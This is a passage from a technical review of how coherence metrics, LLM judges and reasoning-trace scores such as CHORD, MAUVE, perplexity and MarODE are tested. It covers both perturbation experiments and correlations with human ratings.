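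Results were no better in other applications. On machine-written summaries, the unified model agreed with human rankings less than the plain entity grid did, though the samples were small. In dialogue, the task was to pick the real next message from up to 100 candidates. After training for this task, the best coherence model was correct 18% of the time on technical support chats and 7% on conversations with student advisers. The median entries in a competition on largely the same data scored 55% and 14%.

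### Nine kinds of damage

A metric can also miss damage because of where it occurs in a text. In 2023 He and colleagues published stress tests of this kind in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. According to a summary by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, common vector representations could miss reordered sentences, and MAUVE with GPT-2 missed damage near the beginning or middle of a text. MAUVE relies on the hidden state at the last token, which mostly reflects the text just before it.

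Liu, Zhu and colleagues found the same bias in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They inserted one off-topic sentence at the start, middle or end of a passage. The hidden state at the last token responded 16.4 times as strongly to a sentence inserted at the end as to one at the start. With CHORD's prompt, the ratio fell to 1.7.

Their main experiment, from September 2026, adds the paraphrase control that the earlier tests lack. It uses 500 seed passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit posts. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced the paraphrases and the first four kinds of damage below. Simple rules produced the other kinds of damage.

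| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A sentence comes to conflict with another that stays in the passage | "the worst kind of media free-for-all" becomes "the most respectful kind of media coverage" |
| Causal reversal | Cause and effect change places | "opt out" becomes "opt in" |
| Broken transition | A sentence no longer fits what comes before | "but the moon is made of green cheese" |
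| Topic drift | A sentence leaves the subject | "physical education" becomes "chess strategy" |
| Sentence permutation | Sentences change order | |
| Word shuffle | Words change order within sentences | |
| Repetition | Sentences appear twice | |
| Diffusion-model mix | Output from two diffusion language models replaces sentences | |
| Document mix | Sentences from unrelated documents replace the originals | |
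| Paraphrase (control) | The wording changes but the meaning stays | "wrong and horrible" becomes "incorrect and deeply wrong" |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues call the first two kinds relation errors and the next two discourse errors. They edit one, two or three sentences per passage for each of these four kinds, which gives 12 test conditions. The remaining five kinds, which they call structural and mixture errors, affect between 10% and 100% of the sentences and give another 28 conditions.

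They then decided as follows whether a metric had detected a condition:

1. Measure how far the damaged collection's score is from that of a collection of undamaged human passages.
2. Measure the same difference between two random samples of human passages, 200 times over, to learn how much it varies by chance.
3. Express the first result in units of that chance variation: z = (difference − average chance difference) / (standard deviation of chance differences).
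4. Compute z in the same way for the most heavily paraphrased collection, and subtract it from the z for the damaged one.
5. Redraw the 500 seeds at random, with replacement, 200 times and repeat the subtraction each time, using the same seeds for both collections. The metric has detected the damage if the lower end of the 95% interval for the result is above 0.

The subtraction matters for MAUVE with GPT-2, where contradictions gave a z of 27.6 and paraphrases gave 27.3. Without the paraphrase result, the 27.6 would look like overwhelming evidence of sensitivity to contradictions.

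### What each metric detected

The z columns in this table are for the highest severity, with three edited sentences per passage. A dash means the published results cover only that severity.

| Metric | z, contradiction | z, causal reversal | z, paraphrase | Relation and discourse conditions detected (of 12) | Structural and mixture conditions detected (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0 | 26 |
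| Word entropy | 0.6 | −0.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 11 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 0 | 8 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 24 |
| Fréchet-BERT Distance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 17 |
| MMD with MiniLM | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 5 | 17 |
| UniEval, coherence question | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.1 | – | – |
| BARTScore | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | – | – |
| LLM judge | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 | – | – |
| G-Eval | 9.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | – | – |
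| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 | 10 | 28 |

ELECTRA, BERT and MiniLM are smaller language models that supply the vectors. Fréchet-BERT Distance compares the average and spread of two sets of vectors, and the metric in the MMD row uses the same kind of distance as CHORD.

Generative perplexity detected nearly all of the cruder damage but none of the relation and discourse errors. It responded slightly more to a paraphrase than to a contradiction. The editing model writes fluent sentences, so a contradiction may contain no improbable words, and averaging over the whole passage weakens the effect of any that do appear.

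UniEval and BARTScore missed contradiction and causal reversal even when three sentences were edited. The test was somewhat unfair because it ran both metrics without a source text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tried three recent embedding models. None detected causal reversal, and they detected contradiction only under some instructions.

The LLM judge, G-Eval and CHORD all ran on Qwen3.5-27B, and all three detected all nine kinds of damage at the highest severity. At lower severities, CHORD still detected every structural and mixture condition but missed two of the relation and discourse conditions, including causal reversal with a single edited sentence.

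CHORD's z-values are much larger than the judges'. Liu, Zhu and colleagues count this as better separation, and it should mean that CHORD needs fewer texts to detect a given amount of damage. Another sensible comparison is how much the scores change when a text is paraphrased. The judges' scores hardly changed, whereas CHORD gave paraphrases a z of 6.0. All three detected the damage, which is enough for someone who only needs to know whether it is present.

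As in Franca and Tong's comparison, the model that supplies the vectors mattered more than the formula that compares them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues detected only three of the nine kinds of damage when they combined GPT-2's vectors with CHORD's distance, but all nine when they combined CHORD's vectors with the clustering that MAUVE uses. The coherence prompt helps only if the model can use it. On Qwen3.5-27B, the prompted version detected 38 of the 40 conditions, against 29 without a prompt. On GPT-2 XL, it detected two, and in 27 conditions it responded more strongly to the paraphrase than to the damage.

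### Collections and single texts

CHORD's developers built this test around the property their metric is meant to detect, so an independent replication would be useful. They did address the concern that CHORD might respond to patterns typical of an editing model from its own family. When a Mistral model made the edits, CHORD detected 11 of the 12 relation and discourse conditions.

The editor may have reused the same stock absurdities in many passages, so a metric that compares whole collections could detect repeated words such as "moon" and "cheese" rather than the incoherence. Word entropy is slight evidence of this, since broken transitions changed it by 6.0, more than twice as much as paraphrases did. The edits also don't always match their labels. Changing "opt out" to "opt in" reverses an option, but neither version has an obvious cause and effect.

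The paraphrase is also an imperfect control, because only the contradiction changes what the passage claims. A metric might therefore respond to the new claim rather than to the conflict. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no harmless edit can match a contradiction in every respect.

These detections rely on averages over hundreds of passages, which is their main limitation for someone who wants to check one text. Suppose a judge's ratings of individual passages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and damage lowers them by half a point on average. The difference between the averages of two collections of 500 passages has a standard deviation of only about 0.13 points, so the drop is about four times what chance would typically produce. But if the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen damaged passage gets a lower rating than a randomly chosen undamaged one only about 57% of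 the time.

A fixed cut-off can also reject human text. In a separate comparison of text generators, the same LLM judge gave human web text an average score of 3.96 out of 10, so the average human sample would have failed a pass mark of 5. The scores may have been low because the samples were blocks of text packed to a fixed length.

The seeds are also ordinary prose, not arguments, so the results don't show whether any of these metrics would detect a fallacy that involves no contradiction, such as the invalid bridge argument.

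### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

Psychologists who study reading control for content more neatly, by keeping the offending sentence the same and changing what comes before it. In one of their stories, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers have already learned either that she never worries about her diet or that she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and the order is incoherent only in the second case.

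de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, a paper from the March 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), gave 25 such pairs to six open language models. Eighteen pairs came from a psychological study, and the researchers wrote seven more with help from Claude. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event clashes with the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert.

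They looked for signs of the incoherence inside the models and in their answers. The internal measures included the perplexity of the critical sentence and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell coherent stories from incoherent ones using a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They tested each probe on stories it hadn't trained on. They also asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The table gives the share of stories that each approach classified correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

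| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Perplexity of the critical sentence | Model's answer about coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
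| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In every model, the probe at the critical sentence did better than the model's own answer. The models' ratings reflected little of this internal signal. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 out of 7 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B had the widest gap, 6.47 against 4.61. That gap would be easy to detect over a collection of stories, but the model's answers were still wrong about almost one story in four. Asking the models a true-or-false question didn't help.

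The two reasoning models had no clear advantage. They sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for example, called it odd that a character who goes for walks also does other workouts.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and de Langis and colleagues tested no proprietary ones. The gap may be narrower in newer systems. Even with a perfect signal, a check based on the internal measures would face two obstacles.

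The researchers knew which sentence to examine. By the end of the story, the probes were much less accurate. The models may lose the information about the conflict, or they may keep it at the earlier sentence without carrying it forward.

The other obstacle is that perplexity distinguishes the two versions of a story but provides no common threshold. On the original 18 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B gave these average perplexities to the critical sentence:

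| Type of story | Coherent version | Incoherent version |
|---|---|---|
| Character acts against a trait | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Event clashes with the setting | 16.0 | 31.3 |

The incoherent version has a higher perplexity in both rows. But for all six models, coherent sentences in the second row have a higher average perplexity than incoherent ones in the first. Users normally have only one version of a text, so they couldn't tell from a perplexity of 14 whether anything was wrong.

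It's also unclear whether the probes detect incoherence or merely surprise. To test this, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story, which explains the conflict away. In Mary's story, her friend Joan overhears people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary. The cheeseburger then makes sense, although the story still mentions vegetarianism. Probes separated these explained stories from the incoherent ones with 0.41 to 0.64 accuracy, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for the plain coherent stories.

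The researchers suggest that the models may be responding to unexpectedness rather than incoherence, but this doesn't quite fit the probe accuracy of only 0.43 to 0.54 for separating explained stories from coherent ones. If explained stories looked just like incoherent ones to a probe, separating them from coherent ones should have been easy. With 25 stories of each kind, an accuracy near 0.5 can easily be off by ten percentage points or more, so settling the question would take a larger set of stories.

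## Comparisons with human ratings

In a perturbation test, the experimenter chooses how to make the text incoherent. Text from real writers and text generators can be incoherent in other ways, so researchers also compare metric scores with readers' coherence ratings.

The usual statistics compare orderings, because a metric and a reader seldom use the same scale. Kendall's τ takes every pair of texts and counts how often the metric and the readers put the two in the same order:

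> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for guessing. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the metric orders 75% of the pairs the same way as the human raters. Spearman's ρ has the same range, but depends on how many places each item moves between the two rankings.

### Systems and single texts

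Researchers can apply either statistic to systems or to single texts, and the results can be completely different. In this invented example, readers mark four texts from each of three systems out of 10, and a metric scores the same texts out of 100:

| System | Readers' ratings | Metric's scores for the same texts | Readers' average | Metric's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 72, 74, 71, 73 | 7.5 | 72.5 |
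| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 52, 54, 51, 53 | 5.5 | 52.5 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 32, 34, 31, 33 | 3.5 | 32.5 |

The two sets of averages rank the systems identically, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within each system, the metric orders only three of the six pairs correctly, so the correlation there is 0. The metric would therefore help a developer choose among the three systems, but not pick the best of several answers from one of them.

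Across all twelve texts, the metric gets 51 of 62 pairs right (82%), excluding four pairs that readers rated equally. Accuracy is this high because most pairs compare texts from different systems, so the pooled figure hides the problem.

### Seventeen summarizers

*How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (Steen and Markert, 2022) compares coherence measures on SummEval, a dataset in which 17 systems summarize 100 news articles and three experts rate each summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Fewer than 6% of the pairs of summaries in the pooled data come from the same system, so Kendall's τ on the pooled data mostly compares summaries from different systems. Steen and Markert therefore introduced intra-system correlation, which computes τ separately for each system's summaries and averages the results.

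They showed the need to measure correlation within systems by scoring each summary on its number of capital letters. Only three of the 17 systems produce capitals. This score doesn't measure coherence, but its system-level τ was 0.42, slightly above the 0.40 of the best metric in the original SummEval study. After they added a little random noise to break the ties, τ was still 0.23 between systems, but only −0.03 within them.

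| Measure | τ between systems | τ within systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater who agreed least with the others | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa classifier, trained on shuffled summaries | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa classifier, trained on shuffled newspaper articles | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| SumQE, trained on human ratings | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| GRUEN, which adds up checks on grammar, redundancy and focus | 0.72 | 0.18 |
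| BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Entity graph | −0.25 | −0.04 |

Some drop is expected because summaries from the same system are closer in quality and so harder to rank. But the human rater's figure falls only from 0.91 to 0.75, while BARTScore's falls from 0.72 to 0.17. Ignoring ties, BARTScore picks the more coherent of two summaries by the same system about 59% of the time, and the human rater about 88%. The system-level figures are imprecise because there are only 17 systems. BARTScore's 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.89, so the order of the better measures in that column is largely unreliable.

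Bias matrices help to find the cause of such a drop. Take two systems, A and B, where readers prefer A on average. A pair of summaries is consistent if readers prefer the one from A, and inverted if they prefer the one from B. For each kind of pair separately, the tool computes

> τ = 2 × (share of pairs that the measure orders correctly) − 1

Suppose 80 pairs are consistent and 20 are inverted. A measure that always scores system A higher ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, but it gets 1 on the consistent pairs and −1 on the inverted ones. The matrix shows both numbers for each combination of two systems, so bias towards one system is easy to see.

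On SummEval, BARTScore and GRUEN ranked the BART model's summaries above the others almost regardless of readers' ratings. BARTScore did so because it uses the probabilities that BART itself assigns to the text, the same problem as when GPT-2 Large scores its own output.

Steen and Markert found that two of GRUEN's components, a grammar classifier and a penalty for repeated wording, reach a system-level τ of 0.71 with human coherence ratings without the rest of the metric. Neither component depends on sentence order. When they used GRUEN to tell real summaries from shuffled ones, it was right 50.4% of the time. So a score can match coherence ratings fairly well at the system level even if it can't detect scrambled text.

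The entity graph failed partly because it had little to count. In 18% of the SummEval summaries, no two sentences share an entity under the word-matching rule. A newer graph-based neural model identified 84% of shuffled summaries, but its scores barely correlated with human ratings within systems (τ = 0.08). It was trained to compare each text with a shuffled copy, which had the same words and length. When Steen and Markert compared summaries of different lengths, the model tended to score the longer one higher even if it was shuffled. The RoBERTa classifier, which learns a single scale for all texts, didn't have this problem.

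### Emails, reviews and machine-written stories

*Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (Lai and Tetreault, 2018) covers a wider range of writing than summaries of news articles. It introduces the Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence (GCDC), which contains 4,800 everyday texts of 100 to 300 words, split equally among Yahoo forum posts, emails from Hillary Clinton's office, emails from the energy company Enron and Yelp reviews. Three experienced annotators and five untrained online workers rated the coherence of each text as low, medium or high.

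The instructions described a highly coherent text as easy to understand, well organized and free of details that don't support the main point. They also told raters to try to ignore grammar and spelling. Like G-Eval's definition of coherence, they didn't mention logic.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the experts' average rating.

| Method | Yahoo | Clinton | Enron | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
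| Flesch–Kincaid readability formula | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Entity grid | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entity graph | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Neural network that ignores sentence order | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Neural network that reads sentences and paragraphs in order | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The entity grid does worse than the readability formula in three of the four columns, but it distinguishes the highly coherent Clinton emails from shuffled copies 78% of the time. Links between entities evidently contain information about sentence order that has little to do with why readers find an ordinary email hard to follow.

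The network that ignores sentence order does about as well as the one that processes sentences in order. It averages its sentence vectors, so shuffling the sentences wouldn't change its score. That score must depend on something else that correlates with high ratings, such as vocabulary, sentence style or the fluency that raters were supposed to disregard.

Readers also disagree. Lai and Tetreault measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the texts rather than the raters. For the experts, it ranged from 0.30 on Yelp reviews to 0.56 on Yahoo posts, even after a training phase with feedback. For the untrained workers, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. These workers also chose "medium" more often than the experts, perhaps as the safe option.

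This limits how well any metric can do. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

> kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and a perfect metric would correlate with that average at about the square root of the result. With r = 0.30 and three raters, the reliability is 0.56 and the limit is about 0.75. This is rough, since the published agreement figures come from simulated pairs of raters. But the best network reached only 0.33 on Yelp, so noisy ratings explain just part of the shortfall.

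Later models have improved only modestly on these results. In 2018, the best method for each source matched the experts' label for 54–61% of texts. In Liu and Strube's 2025 experiments, a model given only the text averaged 60.1% on GCDC and scored 60.6% on CoheSentia, a dataset of GPT-3 stories. Adding entities and discourse relations raised both figures.

For comparison, always giving the most common label would be right for 41–56% of GCDC texts, depending on the source. On CoheSentia, always answering "high", the top mark, would match the raters on more than half of the stories. Those experiments used small models by the standards of 2026. Liu and Strube cite a 2023 study by Naismith and colleagues in which GPT-4's coherence ratings were comparable to human annotators'.

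### Why perplexity can match readers and miss contradictions

In recent work, metrics appear to agree best with readers when they compare systems. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared CHORD with 3,240 judgements that Pillutla and colleagues had released with MAUVE. Readers had compared texts from eight GPT-2 settings, which differed in model size and in how the next word was chosen. A statistical model turned their preferences into three rankings of the settings, and the table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with those rankings.

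| Metric | "Interesting" | "Makes sense" | "Human-like" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MMD with MiniLM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Fréchet-BERT Distance | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With only eight settings, most of these differences are small. For eight items without ties,

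> ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 504

CHORD's rank correlation of 0.98 means that its ranking differs from the human one by a single swap of neighbouring settings. Perplexity's 0.88 means that the squared rank differences add up to 10, which could be two such swaps and one setting ranked two places too high. These results aren't enough to conclude that CHORD is better at measuring whether text makes sense.

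Perplexity can achieve its 0.88 and still miss all of the relation and discourse damage in the same paper, because a generator's faults tend to occur together. Suppose one generator garbles the wording of 30 texts in 100 and contradicts itself in 20, while a better one garbles 10 and contradicts itself in 5. Perplexity detects only the garbling, but it still ranks the two generators as readers would. The edits in the damage experiment were fluent, so there was no garbling to detect.

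If this explanation is right, the 0.88 depends on which generators were tested. A system that wrote smoothly but often contradicted itself would break the pattern, and newer models are much more fluent than GPT-2.

A second comparison shows that the choice of systems matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues scored samples of web text and of output from two GPT-2 models and four diffusion language models (the last four rows). Higher scores are better except for CHORD and, as it is usually interpreted, perplexity, where lower is better.

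| Source | CHORD | Generative perplexity | MAUVE with GPT-2 | LLM judge (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.002 | 18.9 | 0.95 | 3.96 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.198 | 6.7 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.284 | 10.1 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| ELF-L | 0.512 | 23.2 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| LangFlow | 0.526 | 19.0 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| SEDD | 0.571 | 69.2 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| MDLM | 0.580 | 73.9 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

CHORD and the LLM judge rank human text first, the GPT-2 models next and the diffusion models last. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that a blind human evaluation supports this order. Perplexity ranks both GPT-2 models above human text and scores LangFlow about the same as human text. MAUVE ranks SEDD and MDLM above the GPT-2 models. Neither perplexity nor MAUVE is reliable for comparing such different kinds of generator, although perplexity did well at comparing GPT-2 settings.

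### Judges and readers on 35-word openings

Franca and Tong ran a small study to see whether LLM judges could stand in for human readers. Nine people compared pairs of excerpts, each the first 35 words of a text from one of 12 trained generators or a real web page. They picked the more fluent, natural and coherent excerpt or skipped the pair. Franca and Tong used the 300 usable comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. Four LLM judges rated full-length texts from the same sources in the same way.

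Across the 12 generators, the ratings of one LLM judge, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the readers' ratings. The ratings of another, MiniMax-M3, had almost no correlation with them. MiniMax-M3 scored 93% of its comparisons as ties, nearly always because it labelled both texts bad, so its ratings hardly separated the generators. Nemotron scored 22% as ties. An LLM judge may therefore not agree with people, so a developer has to check the particular model and prompt against human ratings.

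On the same data, ranking the 12 generators by their published perplexities gives a correlation of 0.66 with the readers' judgments, which makes the 0.67 less impressive. Most of the disagreement comes from one model, CoBit-M, which has the best perplexity but came ninth with readers. Without it, perplexity's correlation would be 0.89. CoBit-M's samples also repeat one another far more than any other model's do.

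The correlation also depends on which generators are included. Perplexity and Nemotron's ratings correlate at 0.90 across the trained generators, but at 0.46 when the four training-free samplers are added. Franca and Tong left those samplers out of the human study because their incoherence is obvious, so the 0.66 comes only from texts that nobody had designed to exploit perplexity.

The readers rated two generators, ELF-M and Plaid, above real text. ELF-M's lead of 73 Elo points implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons with real text. Each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so chance alone can easily move its win rate by seven percentage points. All four LLM judges put real text first, but they saw whole texts of 1,024 tokens, while the readers saw only 35-word openings. These are about two sentences long, so even a perfect reader could judge local coherence at most.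 Franca and Tong acknowledge this limit and advise treating the human ratings as broad tiers.

### Whether the ratings reward fluency

A metric that measured only fluency would agree with readers' coherence ratings if readers were actually rating fluency. Franca and Tong's raters made a single choice that covered fluency, naturalness and coherence, so their preferences can't be used to separate the three. The GCDC instructions were meant to separate them by asking raters to ignore bad grammar, but the raters may not have been able to do that.

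GRUEN's grammar and redundancy checks account for nearly all of its agreement with experts' coherence ratings. This could mean that grammar and repetition influenced those ratings. But the summarizers with the best grammar may also have been the most coherent, in which case GRUEN would have ranked the systems well even if the experts had rated coherence perfectly.

Readers can separate coherence from fluency in clear cases, as the experts did with the Harry Kane summary. It is uncertain how much fluency affects their judgments of the many texts that are neither clearly coherent nor clearly incoherent.

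Researchers can test for this if the same raters mark fluency separately. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.60 with coherence ratings and 0.80 with fluency ratings, and the two kinds of rating correlate with each other at 0.75. The partial correlation, which holds fluency fixed, is

> (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.75²)] = 0

The 0.60 looks respectable, but among texts that readers find equally fluent, this metric gives no indication of which are more coherent.

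## Tests on reasoning that reads well but is wrong

Researchers seldom ask raters about logic, so even perfect coherence ratings wouldn't test it. Some newer metrics and graders are meant to catch steps that don't follow, and researchers have tested them on traces with known flaws.

### Trace coherence and trace validity

Developers often train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and rewards the whole response if the answer is right. The reward doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, but developers often claim that the training improves those steps too. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small open model from Alibaba, using GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that mostly take two to eight steps of arithmetic.

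They wanted to know whether the traces were valid, meaning logically sound throughout, but they had no practical way to verify so many traces formally. They measured "trace coherence" instead, which they defined as the absence of four kinds of error:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The trace misreads the problem or adds facts to it | A week doesn't have seven days |
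| False rule | The trace uses the wrong operation, makes an invalid inference or omits a necessary step | Adding two overlapping groups as if they were separate |
| Calculator error | The arithmetic is wrong | One third of 9 is 4 |
| Format error | The final answer isn't in the required box | |

GPT-4o translated each trace into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about "all" and "some", and then labelled the errors. One example in its instructions concerns a survey of 200 students, of whom 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. The trace calculates that 80 like basketball and 60 like chess, and concludes that 140 like at least one. The right answer is 100. The trace double-counts the 40 students who like both. Its arithmetic is correct and every line is on topic, so a metric based on word overlap or similarity would not detect the error.

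This definition of coherence is much stricter than the linguistic one. A trace with none of these errors would use the right facts, the right rules and the right sums, which is close to what logicians call sound. In practice, the metric falls short of this mainly because a language model checks for the errors and can miss them. On a test set with 25 responses for each kind of error and 100 with none, GPT-4o's labels were 57.8% accurate, while always answering "no errors" would have been 50% accurate.

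Samineni and colleagues scored coherence only where the final answer was correct. On problems that both the trained and untrained models solved, the trained model's coherence reached 96% and was consistently higher than the untrained model's. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent, against 0% for the untrained model. This second comparison is less fair because the untrained model had no correct answers to score, so its 0% follows from the definition.

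Some of these figures are also based on several attempts per problem, and a problem counts as coherent if at least one correct response has no errors. If GPT-4o independently passed each of 16 correct responses with a probability of 0.2, at least one would pass 97% of the time.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that the training improves coherence but doesn't guarantee validity. The warning is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how often coherent traces are invalid, because it didn't measure validity or score any traces that reached a wrong answer.

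### Metrics designed for reasoning traces

Other researchers have built metrics specifically for reasoning. Two well-known ones, both from 2023, use natural language inference (NLI) models. An NLI model takes two statements and estimates the probability that one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

ROSCOE is a collection of scores, some of which measure how similar the steps are in meaning, while others use an NLI model to look for contradictions or measure fluency. ReCEval checks whether the steps support one another and whether each adds new information. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that ROSCOE correlated perfectly with damage to the reasoning on many datasets when ROSCOE's developers chose the kinds of damage. The correlation dropped sharply with different kinds of damage.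 Coherence models trained on shuffled articles had a similar problem with translations.

Nandi and colleagues proposed a replacement, MarODE, which by default is the plain average of three components:

> MarODE = (coherence + quality + evidence) / 3

The coherence component turns each step into a sentence embedding and simulates 256 random walks among the steps. From step i, the chance of moving to step j is

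> P(i → j) = exp(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / τ) / [sum of exp(cos(eᵢ, eₖ) / τ) over all other steps k]

where eᵢ is the embedding of step i and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the walk favours similar steps. The score is the share of moves that go to a neighbouring step:

> coherence = (moves to the next or previous step) / (all moves)

The score is high if each step resembles its neighbours more than it resembles the rest of the trace. Backward moves count as much as forward moves, so reversing the trace changes little except where the walks tend to start. The score also depends on the number of steps. If all n steps are equally similar, the share of neighbouring moves in a long walk is 2/n, which is 0.67 for three steps and 0.10 for twenty.

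The quality component is the average of two scores. One penalizes repetition, using the number of words d that appear in one of two steps but not in both:

> non-redundancy = 1 − [average of exp(−d / 4) over all pairs of steps]

Two steps with the same words get the full penalty of 1, and two that differ by eight words get a penalty of 0.14. Short deductions have to reuse their terms, so this score penalizes some good arguments.

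The other half of the quality component, directional consistency, measures whether each step agrees with the one before. If the NLI model gives entailment a probability of e and contradiction a probability of c, the signal for that step is S = (e − c + 1)/2. A "belief" p starts at 0.5 and changes according to a differential equation:

> dp/dt = r × (S − 0.5) × p × (1 − p)

Here r is a constant. Nandi and colleagues solve the equation numerically, but it also has a simple exact solution. If each step lasts one unit of time, then

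> final p = 1 / (1 + exp(−r × [sum of (S − 0.5) over all steps]))

Only the sum matters, so a single bad step hardly affects a long trace. With r = 1 and ten supportive steps, each with S = 0.9, the final p is 0.982. If one of the ten is a contradiction with S = 0.1, p is still 0.961, which lowers the overall MarODE score by less than 0.004. Nandi and colleagues chose this equation because multiplying probabilities made the score jump sharply after a single step. A sharp drop would be better for checking validity, since one invalid step is enough to make an argument invalid.

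Comparing each step only with the previous one also misses errors in conclusions that depend on several premises. For example, both versions of the bridge argument end with the same two sentences, so the signal for the conclusion is the same in both.

The evidence component compares each step with the most similar sentence in a set of supplied evidence. If the similarity is above a threshold, the step scores

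> E = 0.5 + a × P(evidence supports the step) − b × P(evidence contradicts the step)

where a and b are constants, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearest end. The component is the average over all steps. It can catch a step that conflicts with a source, but only if someone provides the source.

### How well MarODE matches damage and human ratings

To test MarODE, Nandi and colleagues had five open models each write 25,800 traces about 8,600 political claims. The models received the correct verdict in advance and had to write reasoning that led to it, so the traces don't show attempts to work out the verdict.

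A program then applied between zero and six of 14 kinds of damage to each trace. Some damaged the argument, for example by distorting "all" and "some" or adding an unsupported conclusion. Others repeated a step or inserted stray hyphens. Every kind lowered the target score by 0.1, so a stray hyphen counted as much as an unsupported conclusion.

In a separate test, three experts rated 150 traces from each of four datasets: EntailmentBank (multi-step entailment), ProofWriter (formal proofs in simple English), GSM8K and StrategyQA (common-sense questions). The table gives Somers' D, which is like Kendall's τ but ignores pairs with the same target score or human rating.

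| Metric | Damaged traces, range over five models | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarODE | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| ROSCOE, average of its scores | 0.06 to 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReCEval | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| LLM judge, 7 billion parameters | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

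MarODE does better than the older metrics in almost every comparison, but it is still weak. Ignoring ties in its scores, a D of 0.29 means it identifies the less damaged of two traces about 65% of the time. Its lead over the LLM judge is little evidence that it would beat current judges, because the judge tested was a small model released in 2024.

The coherence component accounts for much of MarODE's success. On damaged traces, its D by itself is between 0.17 and 0.29, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the quality component. Nandi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning quality depends mainly on coherence. It might equally reflect the kinds of damage they chose, which include reordering the steps and inserting irrelevant material. The experts' ratings don't isolate validity either. Only one of the six questions they answered was directly about whether the verdict followed from the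 steps, and some of the others were about clarity.

### What it means to ignore the conclusion

Nandi and colleagues define the quality of reasoning independently of its conclusion. They want to measure "the direction of idea flow rather than the destination", and none of MarODE's three formulas includes the final verdict.

Scoring a trace without checking its final answer has advantages. The user doesn't need to know the right answer. A student or model that reasons carefully but slips in the last line can still get credit for the rest. A lucky guess also can't raise the score of bad reasoning.

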